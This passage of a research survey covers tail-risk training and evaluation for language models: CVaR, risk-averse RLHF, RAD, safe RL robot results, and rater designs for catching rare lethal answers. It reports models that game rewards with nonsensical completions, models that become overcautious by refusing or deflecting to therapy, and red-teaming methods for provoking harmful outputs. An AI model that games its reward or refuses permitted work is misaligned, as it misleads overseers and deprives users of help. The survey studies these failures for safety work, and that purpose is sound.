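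$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{pL}{\alpha}$$

CVaR therefore multiplies the weight of a rare failure by 1/α. If *p* is larger than α, failures fill the whole tail and CVaR equals *L*, so the multiplier is only 1/*p*. For any other spectral measure, the multiplier can't exceed the largest weight in the table.

A factor of ten isn't enough to put model B in its place. If all ordinary answers from a model score the same, B's average over its worst 10% of answers is 5.2 − 0.00042/0.1, or 5.1958, still comfortably above A's 5.0. B ranks first whenever

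$$pL < \alpha d$$

With *pL* at 0.00042 and *d* at 0.2, A comes first only if α is below 0.21%. A developer who kept α at 10% would need to penalise a lethal answer by 200 points. That is a tenth of the 2,000 points the mean requires, but still far more than a seven-point scale allows.

CVaR can also change *d*, because most ordinary answers no longer count. If B's friendlier tone improves only answers that were already good, B has no lead in the tail, and even a slightly higher failure rate ranks it below A. In practice, this could matter more than the extra weight on lethal answers. A rater's small preference for a friendlier tone would influence the comparison less, unless the tone also improved B's weakest answers.

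*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) points out that if costs can't be negative, a limit on the mean still allows a CVaR of up to 1/α times that limit. With α = 0.1, a robot could meet an average limit of 25 and still average 250 in its worst tenth of episodes, as long as the others cost nothing.

Giving more weight to the worst outputs doesn't help if the sample contains no failures, because the mean, CVaR and the strict worst case are then all calculated from harmless answers. The sample size also limits how small α can usefully be. In a batch of 100, the smallest possible tail is the single worst output, which gets 100 times the weight it has in the mean. To collect 100 lethal answers to train on, B's developer would need to generate about a million outputs.

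### Training language models on their worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to give the worst outcomes more weight, using two old language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Its method, risk-averse RLHF, changes only the last step of ordinary RLHF. The model generates a batch of outputs and a reward model scores them as usual, but training then updates the model using only the lowest-scoring outputs.

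If training used only bad outputs from the start, the model would see too few examples of success. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model that has already learned from good examples, and use whole batches at first. The share of outputs they keep then falls at a steady rate until it reaches α.

In one task, the models had to complete film reviews positively, even when the opening was scathing. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's completions had an average sentiment score of −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. GPT-J's score also improved, from −1.51 with ordinary RLHF to −1.11 with the risk-averse version. Two tasks that asked GPT-2 to continue offensive comments politely gave similar results. The drawback was a small rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For GPT-2 it rose from 44.3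 to 47.4.

These scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst responses to each prompt were. Chaudhary and colleagues compared values of α from 20% to 40%, which multiply the weight of a rare failure by at most five. The method suits failures that are common on difficult prompts, such as continuing an angry review angrily.

The model could also get a high reward without writing well. One opening described an awful film with a stupid plot and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This scored much higher than the more negative completion from ordinary RLHF, but it makes little sense after that opening.

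Risk-averse RLHF also fixes α before training, so a developer who wants a different level of caution has to train another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose caution people can adjust afterwards. They use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in its version for rewards, where high values are good:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

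*G* is the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Every answer above the threshold counts the same, however good it is. If α is 10%, each point by which an answer falls below the threshold counts as ten. A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α. Training raises the threshold if the share of answers below it is less than α, and lowers it if the share is more than α.

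During training, the program picks α at random from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the model writes 32 answers to each prompt. The value of α determines how the model mixes five small sets of adjustments to its weights. This increased training time by about 8% for a model with 70 million parameters and 25% for one with 2.8 billion. Just stating the desired α in an untrained model's prompt worked much less well.

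The researchers then tested values of α that they hadn't used in training. The table shows average safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is safer:

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed α of 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Fixed α of 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| A separate model for each α tested | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| One adjustable model | 8.68 | 9.44 |

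The worst fifth of answers scored about three points lower on safety after training on nearly the whole distribution than after training on the worst tenth. The adjustable model did as well as separate models for each setting.

Extra caution appears to have no downside in this table because the score measures only harmlessness, so a model that refused every request could do well. In the film-review task, Liu and colleagues' smallest model averaged 0.79 on its worst 80% of answers when it had trained on the worst 10%, and 0.89 when it had trained on the worst 90%. The scores varied a lot, but one would expect a focus on the very worst answers to lower the average across a wider range.

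The setting also affects individual answers. Liu and colleagues asked a 2.8-billion-parameter version for a poison to kill a boss. With α at 20%, it refused and suggested getting legal advice or a new job. With α at 80%, it also called the idea illegal, but added that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be done under professional supervision.

Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so their method gives lethal answers extra weight only if the same prompt sometimes gets a safe answer and sometimes a lethal one. Suppose B's lethal answers all come from one prompt in 10,000, which always gets a lethal answer. The worst tenth of the answers to that prompt is no worse than the rest, and the prompt still counts for a ten-thousandth of the total. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst outputs from a whole batch, so their method gives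 lethal answers extra weight even when that prompt never gets a safe answer, provided that the prompt is in the batch.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares all the costs of a new model with those of a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. Ideally, if each model's costs were ranked from lowest to highest, the new model's cost would be equal or lower at every rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. No spectral risk measure would then get worse.

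Two models often fail this test in both directions, because each is better in a different part of the ranking. RAD therefore uses a softer condition:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_{\text{new}}(u),\,0\big)\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The constraint adds up the new model's improvements over the reference, weighted by *w*, and requires the total to be at least κ. It takes the maximum of each difference and zero, so every part of the ranking where the new model is worse is left out of the total. RePO does the reverse by removing the credit for safety, so that safe responses can't offset harmful ones.

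A model can meet the condition even if its worst outputs are worse than the reference model's. Suppose four outputs from the reference model have costs of 4, 4, 4 and 10, and four from the new model have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 20. Three outputs improve by 4 and the last is worse by 10, which RAD counts as 0. With equal weights, the result is (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3, so the new model passes if κ is 3 or less, although its highest cost is twice the reference model's. It would still pass if that cost were a million, whereas a limit on the average cost would catch an increase that large.

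Giving more weight to the costly end helps only if the weights are narrow enough:

| Weights | Reference model's risk | New model's risk | Improvement that RAD counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Linear | 6.6 | 8.75 | 2.25 |
| Worst half (CVaR at 50%) | 7 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Worst quarter (CVaR at 25%) | 10 | 20 | 0 |

With linear weights or CVaR at 50%, the new model is riskier by the chosen measure but still counts as an improvement under RAD. Only CVaR at 25% isolates the output that got worse. Isolating model B's lethal answers in the same way would require a tail of only the worst 0.01%.

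Chittepu and colleagues state that meeting the constraint guarantees a reduction of κ in the chosen risk only if "reverse violations vanish", meaning that the new model isn't worse anywhere that counts. They expect these violations to approach zero as training finishes. But the constraint does almost nothing to reduce them, because slightly improving the new model where it is already worse than the reference adds nothing to the total. A more direct constraint would limit the total amount by which the new model is worse. In the example, this amount is 10/4 = 2.5, so a limit of zero would reject the new model.

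The loophole didn't visibly spoil the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, and each resulting model had a lower risk than the reference by its own measure. They also compared the models with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost:

| Training | Safe responses, by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, by GPT-4o-mini | More harmful | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
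|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% | similar |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 21% | similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% | similar |
| RAD, CVaR at 10% | 97% | 29% | 25% | lower |

GPT-4o-mini judged responses to harmful requests from a separate test, HarmBench, and called the remaining comparisons ties. Chittepu and colleagues say RAD consistently gives more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but the version with equal weights doesn't, and neither does a version based on VaR, at 88%. The benefit seems to come from weighting the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions.

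The version with CVaR at 10% had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, which is consistent with its weights. The power and exponential weights gave nearly the same share of safe responses as CVaR, without its loss of helpfulness. But their largest weights are only about 3, so they would barely affect a failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs. RAD needed two GPUs where Safe RLHF needed four, because it doesn't train a separate network to predict future rewards.

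### When the tail won't come down

Researchers who train robots in simulation have studied these problems for longer, and they can count safety violations exactly. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods for limiting the average number of violations on three navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid entering hazards or causing other violations. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the limit is 25 violations. They then ran 100 episodes with each trained robot and averaged the violation counts from the ten worst to estimate CVaR at 10%.

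| Task | Training method | Task score | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
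| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. CPO is the clearest case of a good average hiding a bad tail. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. The other eight entries exceeded the budget even on average, so a tester wouldn't need CVaR to reject them.

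A later comparison is more extreme. On a task called PointPush1, a method that Tetteh and Fleming call OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. The worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the mean, so, allowing for rounding, nearly all the cost came from those ten episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways to tighten the limit on PointGoal1. The first learned to predict which situations were still safe, and the second told the robot how much of its budget remained. The third raised the penalty according to the worst recent episodes. The fourth predicted the range of possible costs for each action and penalised the upper end. As the penalties grew, the task score fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. None of the 17 robots they tested this way came within the budget. When they repeated the third and fourth methods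 on PointButton1, the robots achieved almost nothing, and their worst tenth of episodes still cost 8 to 17 times the budget.

So these robots became useless and still weren't safe. This may be because stopping isn't always harmless. A robot stuck in a hazard adds to its cost at every step, and the episodes with the highest costs did accumulate them over long stretches.

Results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated animal or walking robot must move without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC combines a penalty on the predicted tail cost with a method for exploring promising actions. It kept the tail cost within budget in every training run on three tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On the HalfCheetah task, its worst-tenth cost was 0, compared with an average of 597 for SAC-Lagrangian, and OQ-SAC still did the task well.

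The improvement wasn't all due to CVaR. Several methods worked where good, safe behaviour was easy to find. On the two tasks where the researchers tested this, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost also met the tail budget in every run. Lowering the average-cost limit from 25 to 5 or 10 during training sometimes worked too, although they tried this only once per setting.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe and had high scores. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes had both a low safety cost and a high score. But every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

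Another experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with a single training run for each number. With one hazard, 90% of episodes met the budget and the worst tenth had a cost of 41. With two hazards, 94% met the budget, but the worst tenth had a cost of 116. A tester who counted safe episodes would have preferred the robot trained with two hazards. With sixteen hazards, the tail cost reached 397. No version was safe, so the experiment doesn't show at what number of hazards control becomes possible.

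Keswani and colleagues also trained robots with a penalty based on CVaR, and their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that the main results report only average costs, so they don't show whether the worst outcomes improved.

Most medical questions probably resemble the locomotion tasks more than the navigation tasks. Model B already gives good, safe answers 99.99% of the time, and unlike a robot in a hazard, it can usually decline to answer without making things worse. Requests where useful and dangerous information overlap, such as questions about laboratory methods, may be more like the navigation tasks. For those requests, giving more weight to the worst outcomes might lead mainly to refusals.

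### What training on the tail costs

Over-caution is the most visible drawback. RAD's version with CVaR at 10% was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the navigation robots lost nearly all their ability to do the task. CVaR doesn't change when a good answer gets better, so training on it alone does little to improve good answers. Developers can reduce this problem by applying the tail measure only to harm and continuing to maximise average helpfulness, as RAD does. They can also choose weights that never reach zero, such as RAD's exponential weights. Whether the remaining loss in performance is acceptable depends on the use; a hospital might accept duller answers than a novelist would.

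Errors in the cost model are a harder problem because they collect in the tail. Suppose a cost model correctly gives high costs to every lethal answer from B, but also mistakenly gives them to 1% of B's harmless answers. A developer who trains on the worst 1% of B's answers would be training on about 99 false alarms for every lethal answer. B would learn to avoid whatever triggers high costs, such as mentioning doses at all. If the cost model instead gave some lethal answers low costs, those answers would never enter the tail.

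A result by Keswani and colleagues shows how quickly errors can grow. If the typical error in the estimated cost distribution is δ (more exactly, the root mean square error), the estimate of CVaR can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

If δ is 1 point, the limit is about 3 points for the worst 10% and 100 points for the worst 0.01%. The limit was derived for a network that predicts a robot's costs, but the same arithmetic applies to a cost model's errors on text. The error reaches this limit only if the model's errors are concentrated in the tail.

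People can check just the answers that the cost model scored as worst, which would expose false alarms but not the lethal answers it failed to flag. A second judge can also help. Liu and colleagues used a different model, Gemma 4, to score safety, and its preferences broadly matched their main results, though they still recommend human evaluation.

With α at 10%, a developer who simply keeps the worst outputs for training also wastes nine in ten of the outputs that the model generates. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this waste as a central challenge for CVaR training. Its method samples low-reward outputs more often, so that rare failures produce more updates. In principle, this is the best option for model B because it can supply lethal answers that an ordinary batch would lack, but the reward model must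 still recognise them.

Training on more samples of bad behaviour doesn't always prevent it. In two of Tetteh and Fleming's four approaches to navigation, training revisited the highest-cost steps more often in at least some runs, but still failed to control the worst outcomes. Estimates based on a small tail are also noisy. Each of their CVaR estimates uses ten episodes, so one disastrous episode can change it substantially.

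Scoring models strictly by their worst case lets tiny probabilities decide everything, because A and B can in principle give the same worst answer, however unlikely it is. CVaR avoids this because it limits the extra weight given to bad outcomes. With α at 0.1%, B's score falls to 5.2 − 0.42 = 4.78, and A wins. An equally severe failure with a probability of one in a trillion would lower the score by only about four billionths of a point.

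The limit on weight keeps a very rare failure from dominating CVaR only if severity also has a limit. A one-in-a-trillion failure with a penalty of a trillion points would dominate CVaR just as it would dominate the mean. That can't happen on a seven-point scale, but the developer then has to choose a very small α to make up for the severity the scale can't record.

There is no standard way to choose α. Liu and colleagues report that studies of energy systems often try values between 1% and 10%, and that people in other fields usually follow regulations or compare several values. For medicine and other high-stakes uses, they recommend that developers allow only a tested range of α and record each choice. Otherwise, users could adjust α to make a model less careful as well as more careful.

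## How can raters be asked about the worst case?

Training on the worst outputs works only if someone has identified them, and raters who are asked which model is better have little reason to look for them. Developers can change which outputs raters see, ask about severity separately from quality, ask how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, or have raters try to provoke harmful outputs.

### Choosing what raters see

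Suppose a model has written 100,000 outputs and raters have time to read 1,500. A filter, such as a small model trained to recognise harmful text, flags 500 outputs. Raters read all of these and mark 20 as harmful. They also read 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the other 99,500 and mark one as harmful. Each output in the random sample stands for 99.5 unflagged ones, so the estimated number of harmful outputs is

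$$20 + 1 \times \frac{99{,}500}{1{,}000} \approx 120$$

More than 80% of this estimate comes from a single output. The estimate would have been 20 if the random sample had contained no harmful outputs, and about 219 if it had contained two. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to about 570. A second person should check that output before anyone relies on the estimate.

Raters still learn far more with the filter, because it gives them 21 harmful outputs to study, while a random sample of 1,500 would contain about two. The filter may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, since 4% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Testers could mix the flagged and random outputs without telling raters which are which, so that raters don't skim the random ones. No one has tested whether this would lower the miss rate for AI outputs.

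Pinterest has used a more flexible version every day for over a year, to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

$$\text{views} \times (s^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

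Here *s* is a risk score from existing safety models, and γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky posts. The small number ε gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. Pinterest then weights each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. For the same number of labels, this sampling method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

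Relying too heavily on the filter makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but at 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When γ is high, a harmful post that the filter scores as safe rarely enters the sample, and when it does, it represents a huge number of other posts. A worse filter made the simulated estimates less precise but didn't bias them.

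*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with language models. When sampling covered the failures poorly, some weighted estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because a rare failure happened to appear once. Pinterest's system flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate, and specialists check those posts before the company accepts a rise as real.

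False alarms matter more than misses when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of all recorded violations are false. In the example above, raters with that error rate would wrongly flag about one of the 1,000 random outputs, which could account for the whole second part of the estimate.

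Filtering works best when failures resemble each other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures follow patterns and uses a few early failures to learn where to sample next. Uniform sampling would need about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value.

Model B's 100,000 outputs would include about ten lethal answers. If the filter caught eight, the random sample would have only a 2% chance of including either of the other two. The estimate would therefore usually be 8, and occasionally above 100. Estimates would be right on average, but a single estimate would be close to the truth only when the filter caught nearly everything.

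### Recording severity separately

Raters can also see the same outputs as before but give separate scores for quality and severity of harm. Safe RLHF already labels harm separately from helpfulness, but its labels only distinguish safe responses from harmful ones. A severity scale would also distinguish minor harms, such as a rash, from deaths.

Medicine has ready-made scales for rating how severe a harm is. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the World Health Organization's five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" includes harm that requires a life-saving intervention. The clinicians also gave a short reason for each rating, which lets someone else check it.

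*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) ties a scale from 0 to 5 to specific examples. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. An answer's overall score is its highest score in any of six categories, such as doses or advice about urgency, so good advice in one part can't offset dangerous advice in another.

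But Doshi then compares six models by their average scores over 200 questions, which range from 1.24 to 1.43. Changing one answer from harmless to catastrophic would raise a model's average by 5/200, or 0.025, which is well within the margin of error. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, also grades harm from 0 to 10 and proposes a metric called "Average Harm Severity". A severity scale helps more if testers report how many outputs reached each level.

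Combining several raters' scores can hide a catastrophe too. Doshi averages the scores of three model raters within each category, so if one gives a dose the maximum 5 and the others give it 0, it scores 1.7. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which grades factual errors, brings in a third judge when two disagree by more than one point and takes the median. If only one of the three notices a serious error, the other two outvote that judge. For catastrophic outputs, it would be safer to have a specialist review anything that even one rater gives the top score.

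*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), used severity scores to compare GPT-5 with the older model o3. Both models answered 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five human reviewers rated the safety of each answer from 0 (clearly unsafe) to 3. The share of answers rated 2 or 3 rose only from 85% with o3 to 90% with GPT-5, but the share rated 0 fell by half. A simple safe/unsafe count would have missed much of this improvement.

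Reviewers also said which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety. Their choice is again an overall verdict, but the separate ratings let researchers see the judgments behind it.

It is less clear how consistently people rate severity. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, raters agreed fairly well on whether a prompt was harmful (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on severity (0.43 to 0.56). They ranked categories of harm almost identically, but one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4. The results of a fixed cut-off, such as "reject anything rated 4 or more", would therefore depend heavily on who did the rating.

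*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found much better agreement, 0.80, on how harmful models' outputs were. Some kinds of harm are probably easier to grade than others. Doshi's model raters agreed reasonably well about doses (0.71), but much less about mentions of high-risk drugs (0.19) and overconfident claims (0.31), the two categories that depend most on clinical judgement.

Percentage agreement can make a scale look more reliable than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model gave mental-health conversations severity scores, which matched two experts' judgements on whether a conversation was harmful in 78% to 87% of cases. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. If most of the samples are harmful, a judge who calls everything harmful will agree with the experts most of the time.

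The form must also cover what an answer leaves out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions separately from harmful statements. Abruptly stopping benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, can be dangerous, so an answer that omits this warning can be dangerous even if it contains no false statements. The test lists six to eight critical actions for each case so that the grader has specific items to check. Even so, the grader marked at least one action as missed in 98 of the 329 responses that it labelled as covering every action.

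### Letting one grave harm reject a batch

A veto is stricter than a severity score. The rater still judges quality, but the whole batch fails if even one output is confirmed as catastrophic. Some nursing exams work this way. At the Norwegian university described in *The Storm Within*, students need 60% at each station of a practical exam, but they fail automatically if they endanger a patient, for example by giving an injection without checking the patient's identity.

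The rating form has to state whether one dangerous answer overrides the good ones. In *Using cultural historical activity theory to reflect on the sociocultural complexities*, most examiners in a clinical exam said that students had to practise safely to pass, but the mark sheet had no specific criterion for safety, and some examiners departed from the marking criteria. Raters of AI outputs might also disagree about whether an answer recommending a lethal dose should override nineteen good ones if nobody tells them.

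With a veto, one false alarm is enough to reject a whole batch. If a rater wrongly calls 1% of harmless outputs catastrophic, a veto would reject 18% of harmless batches of 20 outputs and 63% of harmless batches of 100. Requiring a second, independent rater to agree would cut the 63% to about 1%. But if each rater misses 30% of catastrophic outputs, both will flag only 49% of them. A second rater who knows an output has been flagged would probably miss fewer.

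Exam designers face a similar trade-off. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, exam results tend to be more reliable when strong parts can offset weak ones than when students must pass every part. This is a reason to limit vetoes to grave harms and let ordinary faults average out.

OpenAI built a form of veto into the training of GPT-5. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

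$$r = h \times s$$

An answer with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A friendly tone therefore can't make up for a lethal dose in the same answer, but other good answers still can, because training averages over answers.

A veto on whole batches would prevent that only when the batch contains a lethal answer, and model B's small batches rarely contain one. Nobody has tested how well raters apply a batch veto to AI outputs, either.

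### Asking what a catastrophe is worth

A severity scale ranks outputs, but it doesn't show how many good answers would make up for a lethal one. Testers can ask about this directly by having the rater choose between descriptions of two models. One always gives answers worth 4 on the seven-point scale. The other gives answers worth 7, except for a small chance *p* of a catastrophe. Testers vary *p* until the rater has no preference, and record that value.

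Health economists call this a standard gamble. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* uses the same equation with death as the worst outcome. If the rater is indifferent, the two options are worth the same:

$$4 = p \times V + (1-p) \times 7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{4 - 7(1-p)}{p}$$

*V*, the value of the catastrophe, is about −30,000 if the rater is indifferent when *p* is 1 in 10,000, and about −3,000 if the rater is indifferent when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Both chances feel tiny, so a rater could easily give either answer, even though the penalty differs tenfold between them.

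Either value would put model A ahead of B, because A ranks higher whenever a catastrophe scores below about −1,995. But the ranking would change if a rater accepted somewhat more risk. Few people could reliably tell a risk of 1 in 700 from one of 1 in 600, yet an answer of 1 in 700 gives −2,093 and puts A first, while 1 in 600 gives −1,793 and puts B first.

Health research suggests that the answers are unstable even when the risks are much larger. In *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble* (Oliver, 2003), 30 students and graduates chose between a guaranteed number of years in good health and a treatment that might give them more. When failure meant immediate death, the median respondent wanted a 98% chance of success before risking a guaranteed 30 years for 40.

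Oliver then changed the meaning of failure from immediate death to living another 10 or 20 years, and recalculated the value of the certain option. This value should have stayed the same, but in three of four comparisons it shifted reliably, usually upwards. Several earlier studies had found the same pattern. If raters behave like this, the value of a mediocre answer would depend on which disaster was used in the question.

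Loss aversion may explain much of the inconsistency. People seem to treat the certain option as something they already have, and to weigh a loss from it about twice as heavily as an equal gain. When Oliver corrected for this with a factor of 2.25 from earlier research, only one of seven consistency tests still failed. Correcting for the way people misjudge probabilities didn't help. Applying the same factor here would change the catastrophe's value from −30,000 to about −13,300. But the factor comes from choices about money, and Oliver thinks a larger one might suit choices about health.

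Some people won't accept any risk. In each of Oliver's three basic questions, at least one respondent would accept the gamble only if success was certain. The equation gives no finite value for such an answer. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* warns that people who always choose the same way when death is involved can bias the estimates for everyone. A developer should report how many raters refuse every gamble instead of assigning their answers an arbitrary large value.

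The form can also limit how bad a rater can say the catastrophe is. In *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, patients chose from a menu, in steps of 5%, the highest risk of death they would accept. With that menu, a rater who accepted the smallest risk above zero would give the catastrophe a value of only −53, which is not nearly low enough to put A first.

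Many people also find these questions hard. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, 125 of 407 participants gave inconsistent answers to standard gambles, compared with 84 on a simple rating scale.

Asking raters for a price instead of a probability doesn't solve the problem. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 people said how much they would give to save groups of different sizes. They offered about £13,000 for one person in their own country, but only £721 per person, or about £23,000 in total, for a group of 32. A rater might similarly penalise a model that could kill 32 people less than twice as much as a model that could kill one.

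Fear can also make people less sensitive to probability. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes research in which people's recommendations about preventing cancer depended mainly on how severe and worrying it seemed, while those about high blood pressure depended more on the risk. Raters may therefore react similarly to a lethal dose whether it appears once in 1,000 answers or once in 10,000.

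Trade-off questions can still work for ordinary differences. When Whitfill and Slocum's raters put a price on each improvement, training favoured the right model more often than when raters only chose the better answer. Nobody has shown that such questions work for catastrophes. It is probably better to ask raters about the actual decision, such as whether they would accept one lethal answer in 10,000 for slightly friendlier advice, and to repeat the question with different risks. If their answers don't change with the risk, they show how raters feel about a lethal answer but not how much risk they would accept.

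### Having raters look for harm

Raters can also try to make a model misbehave. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers tried to get Anthropic's models to help with a crime or use toxic language. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that response. This produced about 44,000 comparisons, roughly four per conversation.

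Training on both these comparisons and comparisons about helpfulness made the models much less harmful than training on helpfulness alone. The search also gave raters a reason to follow a conversation to its worst point instead of stopping at the first mild fault.

The data recorded which response was worse but little about how bad it was. Workers could state how strongly they preferred one response to the other, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and gave the rest equal weight.

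Bai and colleagues' main reservation was that the models learned too little about handling harmful conversations. Because each conversation followed the more harmful response, the data contained few examples of a model responding well after the first turn. A model could score well by flatly refusing, and some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted models to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

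They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have workers choose the best response instead. But in early trials, some workers who had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful response got confused and made mistakes. Developers could have one person write the attack and another choose the best reply.

OpenAI's later training method for GPT-5 deals with the same weakness by rewarding useful refusals. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model can still earn a high reward by explaining the risk and suggesting a safe alternative. In a controlled experiment, this raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. Models did that scoring, but the new method also did better in the human study.

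Models now do some of the searching too. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an automated search for ordinary instructions that lead computer-using agents to do damage. The search scores what an agent did, so it can also record unpredicted harms. Testing ordinary instructions matters for failures like model B's, which happen to parents asking innocent questions rather than to people trying to provoke the model.

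A search can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. If workers find 50 lethal answers in a month, they can't tell whether the model gives one in every hundred conversations or one in every million, because nobody knows how likely an ordinary user is to write the same prompts.

### Cost, strain and what each design misses

| Design | Cost | Strain on raters | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
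| Filter and random sample | A fixed number of readings, plus building the filter | High for people who read flagged outputs | Rare harms that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Severity scale or veto | More questions per output, and second readings | About the same as ordinary rating | Harms absent from the batch or not covered by the form |
| Trade-off questions | A short interview per person | Imagining deaths, but no harmful outputs to read | Any harm the question doesn't describe |
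| Search for harm | Many long conversations with skilled workers | Highest, since workers try to produce upsetting content | Failures that nobody thinks to provoke |

Trade-off interviews are the cheapest. Oliver's 30 interviews took 15 to 30 minutes each and cost £360 in payments, at £12 per interview. Severity ratings can become expensive if testers want many opinions on each output. The first phase of *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) collected 47,408 harm ratings for 2,904 responses, or about 16 each. Using models to label content can cut the cost, by about 95% per label at Pinterest, but people still need to check those labels.

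Filtering saves time by concentrating the most upsetting material. In the first example, someone who reads only flagged outputs sees one harmful output in every 25, compared with about one in 1,000 in the random sample. Pinterest uses a model for most of the labelling and gives trained reviewers fewer cases, with safeguards for their wellbeing. Anthropic warned its workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to ordinary conversations.

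The designs are more useful together. Workers who search for harm might discover that a model confuses two children's medicines. A developer could then train the filter to flag answers about those medicines, estimate how often the mistake occurs in real use, and have doctors rate the severity of each case. Trade-off questions would help the developer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

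## How can judgements about the worst case be checked?

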